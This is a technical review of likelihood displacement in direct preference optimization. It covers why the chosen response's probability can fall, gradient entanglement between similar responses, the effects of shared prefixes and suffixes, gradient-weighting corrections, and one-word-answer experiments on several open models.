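# Similarity between chosen and rejected responses as a cause of likelihood displacement

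## How preference training works and what likelihood displacement is

Likelihood displacement is a side effect of training language models on human preferences. The model learns to favour a preferred answer over a dispreferred one, but it ends up giving the preferred answer a lower probability than before. This occurs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and with several methods built on the same idea. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the probability lost by the preferred answer goes to other text, which may be a harmless paraphrase or the opposite of what the trainers wanted.

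According to one explanation of likelihood displacement, the probability of the chosen response falls most when the two responses in a training pair are similar. Evaluating this explanation requires knowing how a model scores a response and what the training loss constrains.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a vector, the hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, the token unembedding, which does not depend on the text. A token's score is the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's unembedding, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then appends a token, computes a new hidden embedding from the longer text, and repeats.

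A whole response gets its probability by multiplication. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write this as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_{x,y_{<k}}\big)_{y_k}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before $y_k$. The hidden embedding of the prompt and those earlier tokens is $h_{x,y_{<k}}$, the rows of $W$ are the token unembeddings, and $\theta$ denotes all trainable parameters.

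Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the response is their product, 0.01. Products of hundreds of such numbers become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response.

Two responses that open with the same words have identical hidden embeddings up to and including the one that predicts the first differing token. After that, the embeddings differ even where the words are the same, because each embedding depends on all the preceding tokens. The size of the difference varies by model, and it affects what training does to the words that the two responses share.

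### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The labels mean only that $y^+$ was judged better than $y^-$, so a chosen response can be mediocre and a rejected response can be good.

Trainers can get preference pairs by sampling several responses from the model itself and having people, or another AI system, pick the better one. Rafailov and colleagues did this in a small test on film reviews. They gave a model 25,000 opening fragments, sampled four continuations for each, and used a sentiment classifier to judge all six possible pairs. Trainers can also take pairs from a fixed dataset, such as UltraFeedback, AlpacaFarm, or TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with a preferred and a dispreferred summary of each.

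Where the chosen and rejected responses come from affects how similar they are. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often similar. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from models that already had some safety training, and both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

Training on preference pairs usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. Sometimes these are the chosen responses from the preference dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the model that produced the pairs is not available. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the chosen responses before preference training begins, so their probability has more room to fall.

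### The DPO loss and the margin

Before DPO, training a language model on preference pairs usually took two stages. Trainers first fitted a separate reward model, which scores responses, to the pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's expected score, with a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss function can replace both stages.

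They start from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which a rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalized reinforcement-learning problem has an exact solution: the optimal model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divides by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$. Solving that for the reward gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

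$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. The penalty's weight is $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

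The cancellation is convenient, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. It also leaves a loss in which the two responses enter only through a difference. Write the margin as the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(\text{margin of the model}-\text{margin of the reference})\big)$$

The reference model is frozen, so its margin is constant, and training can lower the loss on a pair only by widening the model's own margin. Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities does not change the loss.

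Suppose, for example, that the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one at −11, and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −11 | 1 | 0.69 |
| After training, both fall | −14 | −25 | 11 | 0.31 |
| After training, chosen rises | −6 | −17 | 11 | 0.31 |

The last two rows have the same margin and hence the same loss, even though the chosen response has become about 55 times ($e^4$) less likely than at the start in one and about 55 times more likely in the other.

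Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification, because the loss specifies how the margin should change but not how each of the two log-probabilities in it should change. Razin and colleagues list four other published losses or families of losses, including IPO and SLiC, that also depend on the model's log-probabilities only through the margin. Some variants add a separate term that directly raises the chosen log-probability, and those do distinguish between the last two rows.

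Under-specification allows the likelihood of the chosen response to fall but does not by itself cause the fall. Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient of the loss as having one term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response and another that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one, and each term has that effect when applied alone. But both terms update the same parameters, so a change that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. Whether it does depends on how closely the model's computations of the two responses are tied, which is why their similarity matters.

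### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

In practice, the probability of the chosen response often falls. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR with a range of margin-based losses. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both tended to drop, but the rejected one dropped further, so the margin grew as intended. They also show a run in which both rose while the margin grew. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, tracked the reward implicit in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference model's. For chosen responses, this reward rose briefly and then declined markedly after step 1,000.

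Razin and colleagues gave the effect its name and a formal definition. Take a model before and after training with a preference loss, and suppose that training did reduce the loss. Likelihood displacement occurred on the dataset if the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

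Likelihood displacement has occurred for a single pair if the log-probability of its chosen response is lower after training than before, as in the middle row of the table above.

The definition requires the loss to go down, which excludes runs in which training broke. It does not mention the rejected response, though that response's likelihood typically falls too. It compares only two endpoints, so whether a run like the one in *ACPO* counts as displaced might depend on when the trainers stopped it. A dataset average can hide that some chosen responses became more likely while others became less likely, and long responses can dominate the average because log-probabilities are sums over tokens. The claim about similarity therefore has to use the definition for single pairs, or at least for subsets of them.

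Papers define displacement differently. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, use "probability displacement" to mean that the probabilities of both responses approach zero, which is a stronger condition than a fall in probability.

The chosen response can become less likely without the model getting worse. Any one long text has a tiny probability, and the model may shift some of that probability to an equally good rewording. Razin and colleagues therefore look at where the probability goes. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite.

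Their tests with one-word answers contain both kinds of displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, but the words that gained notably included variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. A measure that predicts how far the preferred answer's probability falls therefore may not predict how much harm the fall does.

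In the most serious case Razin and colleagues report, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. They do not claim that such outcomes are typical. DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which they take as a sign that displacement there is often benign. How serious the problem is remains an open question. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and uses the lost refusals as its example.

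### What it means for two responses to be alike

Yuan and colleagues built a dataset of pairs in which, for example, the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected response replaces "positive" with "negative". These responses are clearly similar, but there are several ways to measure how similar they are.

The simplest measure of similarity is the number of shared tokens. Here the responses share their first three words and their last five. Edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and normalized edit distance divides that number by length. If every word is one token, the edit distance here is 1 and the normalized distance is 1/9. Hidden embedding similarity is the inner product of vectors the model computes for the two responses. It can use the last vector of each response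 or, as in the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score of Razin and colleagues, the sum of the vectors over all positions, with a correction for the size of the chosen response's sum. Gradient similarity is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and it directly measures how much a change to one response's log-probability affects the other's. For single-token responses, the inner product of the two token unembeddings serves a similar purpose.

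Measures of similarity between responses can disagree. "No" and "Never" have no token in common, so their normalized edit distance is 1, the maximum. "Yes" and "No" have the same distance, even though they are opposites and "No" and "Never" are close in meaning. Two refusals in different words can likewise have a large edit distance but similar representations in the model. Anyone can compute shared tokens and edit distance from the text alone, but embeddings and gradients depend on the model, so the same pair may count as similar for one model and not for another.

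The idea that similarity between responses causes likelihood displacement came from two 2024 papers. Pal and colleagues observed that the chosen response's log-probability fell when the edit distance within pairs was small, and Tajwar and colleagues also pointed informally to similar preferences. By 2025 researchers commonly repeated the idea. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), in its survey of earlier work, describes DPO as lowering the probability of preferred responses "especially when completions are similar". The idea can be tested because, if it is right, the chosen log-probability should fall further under the same loss when the two responses are more alike, and making them less alike should reduce the fall.

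Other explanations of displacement do not involve similarity. Tajwar and colleagues also blamed limited model capacity and the presence of many training examples, and a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others blamed the supervised stage that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt, in models of up to eight billion parameters, and in models that had not gone through that stage. These factors are therefore not necessary, though they may still make displacement worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains whether a response becomes more or less likely in a training step by the gap between how often it truly wins its comparisons and how often the current model implies it should.

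Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the reinforcement-learning problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In any optimum of that version, every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, has at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The theorem describes an idealized optimum, which a few passes of gradient descent may never reach. It also doesn't depend on how similar the two responses are, so on its own it gives no particular reason to expect chosen responses to lose the most probability in the most similar pairs.

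## Gradient analysis of pairs that share most of their tokens

The DPO loss allows the chosen log-probability to fall, but whether it does depends on how training on one response affects the log-probability of the other. In October 2024, Yuan and colleagues calculated how much one small training step changes each log-probability. The change depends partly on the inner product of the two log-probabilities' gradients, which tends to be large when the responses share most of their tokens. This is the main mathematical argument that similar pairs cause likelihood displacement. The argument holds only under certain conditions, and its conclusion differs between tokens shared at the start of the responses and tokens shared at the end.

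### The effect of one training step

Suppose a trainer updates the model on a single preference pair. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the chosen log-probability, a vector that holds its derivative with respect to each trainable parameter, and let $g^-$ be the gradient of the rejected log-probability. Differentiating the DPO loss for this pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-c\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad c=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(\text{margin of the model}-\text{margin of the reference})\big)$$

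The positive number $c$ multiplies both gradients. It starts at $\beta/2$ because the model and the reference begin with the same margin. It shrinks towards zero as the model's margin grows.

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta c\,(g^+-g^-)$. If the step is small, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. Hence

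$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx\eta c\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx\eta c\,\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The squared norm $\|g^+\|^2$ is how much the chosen response's log-probability would rise if training only increased it. The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is how much it falls because the same step lowers the rejected response's log-probability. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

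Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change gives the change in the margin, $\eta c\,\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore never raises the loss on the pair, even if it makes the chosen response less likely.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the inner product of the two gradients is smaller than both squared norms, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. If it lies between the squared norms, both responses become less likely when the rejected gradient has the larger norm, and both become more likely when the chosen gradient does. It can't be larger than both squared norms, since it is at most the product of the two norms. The table gives an example of each case, with all changes in units of $\eta c$.

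| $\|g^+\|^2$ | $\|g^-\|^2$ | Inner product | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Change, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The formulas describe a training step on a single pair. In practice, each step averages gradients over a batch, so the other pairs in the batch affect a chosen response's log-probability too. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update, which changes the inner products. In TL;DR runs, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected log-probabilities of evaluation pairs rose and fell together from step to step. The model had not trained on these pairs, so the changes came entirely from updates on other pairs.

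### Why similar gradients are not enough

Dividing the condition for a fall by the two norms turns it into a condition on the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The chosen response falls if

$$\cos(g^+,g^-)>\frac{\|g^+\|}{\|g^-\|}$$

In the table's example with norms 2 and 3, the cosine threshold is 0.67. An inner product of 5 gives a cosine of 0.83, which is above the threshold, and an inner product of 2 gives a cosine of 0.33, which is below it.

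However similar the responses are, the chosen response's likelihood can fall to first order only if the rejected gradient has a larger norm than the chosen gradient, because the cosine between the two gradients cannot exceed 1. Similarity makes a fall possible, but it is not enough when the norms are equal or the chosen gradient's norm is larger.

Similarity can also make the chosen log-probability move much more than the margin grows. Suppose the gradients are nearly equal, with $g^+=(2,\,0)$ and $g^-=(2.1,\,0.1)$. The chosen log-probability changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −0.22, so the margin grows by only 0.02, and the chosen log-probability falls by ten units for each unit of margin gained. If instead $g^-=(1.9,\,0.1)$, the changes are +0.2 and +0.18, and the chosen log-probability rises by ten units for each unit of margin. In general, the movement per unit of margin can be as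 large as $\|g^+\|$ divided by $\|g^+-g^-\|$, which grows without limit as the gradients approach each other.

Each step on a similar pair changes the model little, but the margin also grows slowly, so $c$ stays high and the pair keeps contributing to the updates. Over many steps, the likelihood of the chosen response can shift a lot while the margin grows only modestly. This is a better reason to worry about similar pairs than the size of the inner product alone. Whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely still depends on which gradient is longer along their common direction. These are first-order results, and the gradients themselves change over a long run.

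There are two reasons to expect the rejected gradient to be longer. If a prediction has two possible tokens and the model gives one of them probability $p$, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the two logits has squared norm $2(1-p)^2$, so less likely tokens have longer gradients. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes them more likely, which tends to shorten their gradients. DPO then makes the rejected responses less likely, which tends to lengthen theirs.

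*InfoPO* (2025) goes further and attributes displacement to the rejected gradient, which it says becomes extremely large as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero and lowers the probability of the chosen response through the tokens they share. It writes the gradient as the derivative of the probability divided by the probability. But the derivative shrinks along with the probability, so the quotient need not become extremely large. In the two-token example, the squared norm is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 1.96 at $p=0.01$, and it cannot exceed 2. The rejected gradient can therefore grow enough to move a pair from the first row of the table to the second, but a small probability does not imply the extreme growth that *InfoPO* describes.

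### Shared tokens before the first difference

If two responses open with the same tokens, the model predicts those tokens from identical hidden embeddings, so they add the same amount to both log-probabilities. These amounts cancel in the margin, which is the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one. Predicting the shared tokens therefore contributes nothing to the DPO loss or its gradient.

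This means that the raw gradient inner product exaggerates the danger of a long shared prefix. Let $u$ be the gradient of the prefix's log-probability, and let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the remainder of the chosen and the rejected response. Then $g^+=u+a$ and $g^-=u+b$, and the change in the chosen log-probability is proportional to

$$\langle u+a,\;a-b\rangle=\|a\|^2-\langle a,b\rangle+\langle u,\,a-b\rangle$$

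The large term $\|u\|^2$ cancels. In the earlier example, $\|a\|^2=4$, $\|b\|^2=9$ and $\langle a,b\rangle=2$. Adding a prefix whose gradient has squared norm 100 and is perpendicular to $a$ and $b$ raises the inner product from 2 to 102 and the cosine from 0.33 to 0.96. The threshold also rises, to 0.98, and the chosen response still gains 2 units.

The prefix can still become more or less likely. Because the same parameters produce all the tokens, learning from the tokens that differ changes the prefix's log-probability by $\langle u,\,a-b\rangle$, which can be negative. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce structured output, adds that when the fine-tuned model gives shared prefix tokens a low probability, DPO provides no direct signal to raise it, because the gradients of those tokens cancel exactly.

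*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) removes the tokens of an exact shared prefix from the loss so that they do not contribute to the gradient. For plain DPO this masking is redundant, because their gradients already cancel. The cancellation fails for losses that divide each response's log-probability by its length, as SimPO does. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 80, the log-probability of each shared prefix token enters the margin with weight 1/100 − 1/80 = −0.0025, so the loss pushes the prefix's likelihood down. If the chosen response is shorter, the loss pushes it up.

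### Shared tokens after the first difference

The margin terms for shared tokens after the first difference need not cancel, because the model predicts these tokens from different contexts. For example, if the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected response has "negative" in place of "positive", the model may assign "judgement" a different probability in each. *TAB-PO* notes that the same is true of punctuation and field names in JSON after the two responses diverge.

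In their Theorem 3, Yuan and colleagues analyze two responses that differ only in one token in the middle. They assume that the model predicts the shared suffix better after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen token but lowers the probabilities of the suffix tokens in the chosen response. If the suffix is long enough, this decrease can outweigh the gain.

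In a simple model, each position has its own adjustable scores for the vocabulary, which the chosen and rejected contexts share. Each context also has its own fixed scores, so the probabilities in the two contexts can differ.

At the point of difference the contexts are still identical. Let $s^+$ be the probability of the chosen token and $s^-$ that of the rejected token. In units of $\eta c$, one training step raises the chosen token's score by 1 and lowers the rejected token's score by 1. A token's log-probability is its score minus the logarithm of a sum over all tokens, and that logarithm changes by $s^+-s^-$. The chosen token's log-probability therefore changes by

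$$1-s^++s^-$$

If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and the rejected token 0.3, the chosen token's log-probability rises by 0.8 and the rejected token's falls by 1.2. The chosen token's log-probability rises whenever the rejected token has nonzero probability, so in this model displacement cannot occur for a pair that differs only in its last token. Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for one-token responses when training changes only the token unembeddings. If the model divides its prediction evenly among $M$ tokens, the gradient inner product of two of them is $-\|h\|^2/M$, where $h$ is the hidden embedding. This is negative, which helps the chosen response.

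Suppose a suffix token shared by both responses has probability 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.8 in the rejected one, and only one other token is possible. The chosen response's gradient pushes the suffix token's shared score up by 0.1, which is one minus its probability there, and the rejected response's gradient pushes it down by 0.2. The net effect is −0.1, and the other token's score rises by 0.1. The suffix token's log-probability then falls by 0.02 in the chosen context and by 0.04 in the rejected one. The loss makes the token less likely in both contexts because this lowers the rejected response's log-probability more than the chosen response's.

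Adding up the tokens gives the following totals, again in units of $\eta c$.

| Shared suffix tokens | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Change, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| 40 | 0 | −2.8 | +2.8 |
| 100 | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |

Forty suffix tokens cancel the gain at the differing token, and any more make the chosen response less likely. The position of the shared tokens matters as much as their number. Two 50-token responses that differ in one token have a normalized edit distance of 0.02 wherever that token is. The chosen response gains 0.8 if the difference is in the last token, but loses 0.18 if it is in the first, because the other 49 tokens then form a suffix.

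The result depends heavily on the assumption about the suffix. If the probabilities are reversed, with 0.8 in the chosen context and 0.9 in the rejected one, each suffix token gains 0.04 in the chosen response and 0.02 in the rejected one. If they are equal, the suffix has no effect. The assumption is plausible after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, since the model has been trained on the suffix in exactly that context. It is less plausible when someone corrects a single word in an answer the model wrote, because the model generated the suffix after the rejected word and may well predict it better there.

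The result also depends on how far the two contexts share parameters. If their scores were entirely separate, each suffix token would gain 0.02 in the chosen response, and a longer suffix would only help. Let $\kappa$ be the strength of the coupling, from 0 for separate scores to 1 for fully shared ones. The change per suffix token is then $0.02-0.04\kappa$, which is negative only if $\kappa$ exceeds one half. In a model that trains only its token unembeddings, $\kappa$ is the inner product of the hidden embeddings in the two contexts divided by the squared norm of the chosen one. A shared suffix is therefore most harmful when the differing word barely changes the hidden embeddings after it, and counting shared tokens does not measure the size of that change.

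In a real language model, changing the hidden embedding changes the scores of all tokens together, so the chosen response may not gain probability even at the token where the two responses differ. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with one-word answers, the probability of "Yes" fell although neither response had a suffix. A shared suffix is therefore one of several causes of displacement.

### Giving the two gradients different weights

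DPO weights the chosen and the rejected gradient equally, and much of the trouble comes from that. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extended the analysis to losses that weight them differently. They write the parameter update as $d^+g^+-d^-g^-$, where the two positive weights depend on the loss. The changes in the log-probabilities, for a small learning rate, are then proportional to

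$$d^+\|g^+\|^2-d^-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad d^+\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-d^-\|g^-\|^2$$

Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the gradients, and suppose it is positive. The chosen response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise exactly when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}\;\le\;\frac{d^+}{d^-}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. The likelihoods of both responses fall below the band and rise above it. For DPO the ratio $d^+/d^-$ is always 1, so the lower bound reduces to the condition of Yuan and colleagues.

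In the example with norms 2 and 3 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8, so DPO's ratio is too low. The table gives the changes for three ratios, with $d^-=1$.

| Ratio $d^+/d^-$ | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 |

The band narrows as the two responses become more similar. Its upper bound is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower bound, a factor of 1.44 in this example but only about 1.02 at a cosine of 0.99. For a nearly identical pair, the ratio has to match $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$ to within about one percent, and batch noise can easily push it outside the band. Chen and colleagues report that the cosine was typically positive in their runs but stayed below 1, which left some room for the ratio to vary.

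Their comparison of published losses shows which ones could stay inside the band. IPO has a ratio of 1, like DPO. SimPO's ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. It also equals 1 when the lengths are equal, so dividing by length doesn't protect pairs that differ in a word or two. CPO, a margin-based loss with an extra term that rewards the chosen log-probability, always has a ratio above 1. The ratio rises as the margin grows, because the margin part of the loss shrinks while the extra term stays constant, and it can eventually exceed the band's upper limit.

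DIL-BCE, a loss that scores each response separately against the reference model, gives the two responses equal weight at the start of training, so it can also lower the likelihood of the chosen response at first. Once the chosen response drops below its reference probability, its weight increases, and as the rejected response drops, the rejected weight shrinks. If the chosen log-probability is 1 below its reference value and the rejected one is 3 below, the chosen weight is already about 15 times the rejected weight. The loss therefore corrects the fall after it has begun, which fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that training may enter the band only after an early stage.

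Chen and colleagues tested the condition by tracking the ratio and the band while training four models, including Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Pythia-410M, the ratio for DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the band, and the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both declined. The ratio for CPO often reached the top of the band or exceeded it, and both log-probabilities rose. DDRO, which also scores the two responses separately, left the band on Pythia-2.8B, so separate scoring did not guarantee success. On Mistral-7B, CPO had short stretches in which both log-probabilities fell, even after a correction had kept the ratio mostly within the band. The condition applies at a single moment in training and does not bound the total change over a run. They also did not sort their training pairs by similarity, so the experiments support the condition but do not show that similar pairs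 are the ones that break it.

The correction, called reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that the ratio moves to $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale. To save time, it estimates the norms from the last trainable layers, and it smooths them over successive steps. At the centre, the chosen response's gain is proportional to $1-\rho$. The correction therefore stops a nearly identical pair from lowering the chosen response's likelihood, but the model also learns little from that pair.

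Reward calibration made the chosen log-probability more stable in most runs, but its effect on benchmark scores is less clear. On Mistral-7B, the average score after one epoch of DPO rose from 24.26 without calibration to 36.44 with it, but after two epochs the two versions scored 36.84 and 36.93. The uncalibrated DPO model also had exactly the same scores as the uncalibrated DDRO model on three tests, including 11.66 on MMLU-Pro and 22.70 on ARC. Both tests are multiple-choice, and these scores are close to what guessing would give. Yet the DPO model solved 37.6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems and the DDRO model solved none. Two differently trained models are unlikely to get identical scores to two decimals by chance, so a fault in the runs or their evaluation may explain much of the twelve-point gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the uncalibrated runs were stable, calibration raised DPO's average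 from 44.80 to 45.28, and the standard errors on the individual tests ranged from about 0.5 to 3 points.

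## Controlled experiments with constructed pairs

In real preference data, similar pairs also differ from dissimilar ones in other ways, such as length and subject. Researchers can control these differences by writing the pairs themselves. In 2024, Razin and colleagues did this with one-word answers, and Yuan and colleagues did it with sentiment labels inside sentences of different lengths. One-word chosen answers lost probability in Razin and colleagues' experiment but gained it in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured the change.

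### One prompt and two one-word answers

Razin and colleagues used 1,000 statements from the Persona dataset. Some express the idea that the ends justify the means, and the others reject it. They asked the model whether it would make each statement. In supervised fine-tuning, which they ran for one pass over the data, they gave each statement that expresses the idea a random label from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". The others got "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely". A model that answers "Yes" to a statement expressing the idea therefore endorses what the trainers wanted it to reject.

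Each preference-training run consisted of 100 steps of DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on a single statement and one pair of answers. There were ten runs for each model and pair, each with a randomly chosen statement. Runs in which the loss rose at any step were discarded so that unstable optimization could not explain the results, which left at least five runs for each setting.

The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability from any step to any later one, averaged over the remaining runs. The last two columns come from variants of the experiment. Razin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning in one and, in the other, replaced DPO with IPO, a loss that pushes the margin towards a fixed target.

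| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO | DPO, no fine-tuning | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
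| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

The chosen answer lost probability at some point in every setting, although the loss was 0.04 or less in three of the IPO settings. The loss was smaller with IPO than with DPO in five of the six rows, but Razin and colleagues had to cut the learning rate tenfold for IPO because training was unstable at higher rates, so the difference does not show that IPO is safer.

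The two identical entries in the first row look like a copying error. Without fine-tuning, OLMo-1B had raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.98 after 5 steps and by 0.93 after 100 steps, which suggests a fall of about 0.05 rather than 0.15.

**Similar and opposite pairs.** These comparisons give little support to the idea that similar meaning makes the chosen response's probability fall further. Excluding the doubtful entry, the fall was larger for the near-synonyms ("No" and "Never", "Sure" and "Yes") than for the opposites ("Yes" and "No") in five of eight comparisons. It was larger for the opposites in the other three, including the drop from 0.99 to 0.03 on Llama-3-8B.

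Razin and colleagues also have a theory of one-word answers, which predicts a larger fall when the inner product of the two tokens' unembeddings is larger. These comparisons don't refute it, because that inner product need not match how similar a reader would judge the words' meanings to be. "Yes" and "No" appear in the same places in text, so a model may well represent them similarly. Testing the theory would require ranking many pairs by that inner product and checking whether the size of the fall in likelihood follows the ranking.

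The answers' meanings had a clearer effect on where the probability went. When the answers were opposites, most of the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer. Vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital or a leading space. On Llama-3-8B, "yes" with a leading space had gained 0.69 in probability after 100 steps.

When the answers were near-synonyms, some of the probability went to tokens that mean the opposite. This harmful shift was clearest in OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", where it was large but brief. After 5 steps, in all eight runs, "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability had risen most, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The top tokens at step 100 were still forms of "no".

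It was also rare on the other fine-tuned models. At step 5 on Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the top three gainers in one run of ten, and "yes" in two. At the same step on Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "No" and "Never" each appeared in one run of five. In actual preference training, however, a trainer might stop at any of these points without knowing which.

The falls in the table start from a peak, whereas the formal definition of displacement compares the model before and after training. In fifteen of the eighteen settings, the chosen answer was more likely after 100 steps than at the start in most or all runs. The exceptions, all after fine-tuning, are "No" over "Never" on OLMo-1B with both DPO and IPO, and "Yes" over "No" on Llama-3-8B with DPO.

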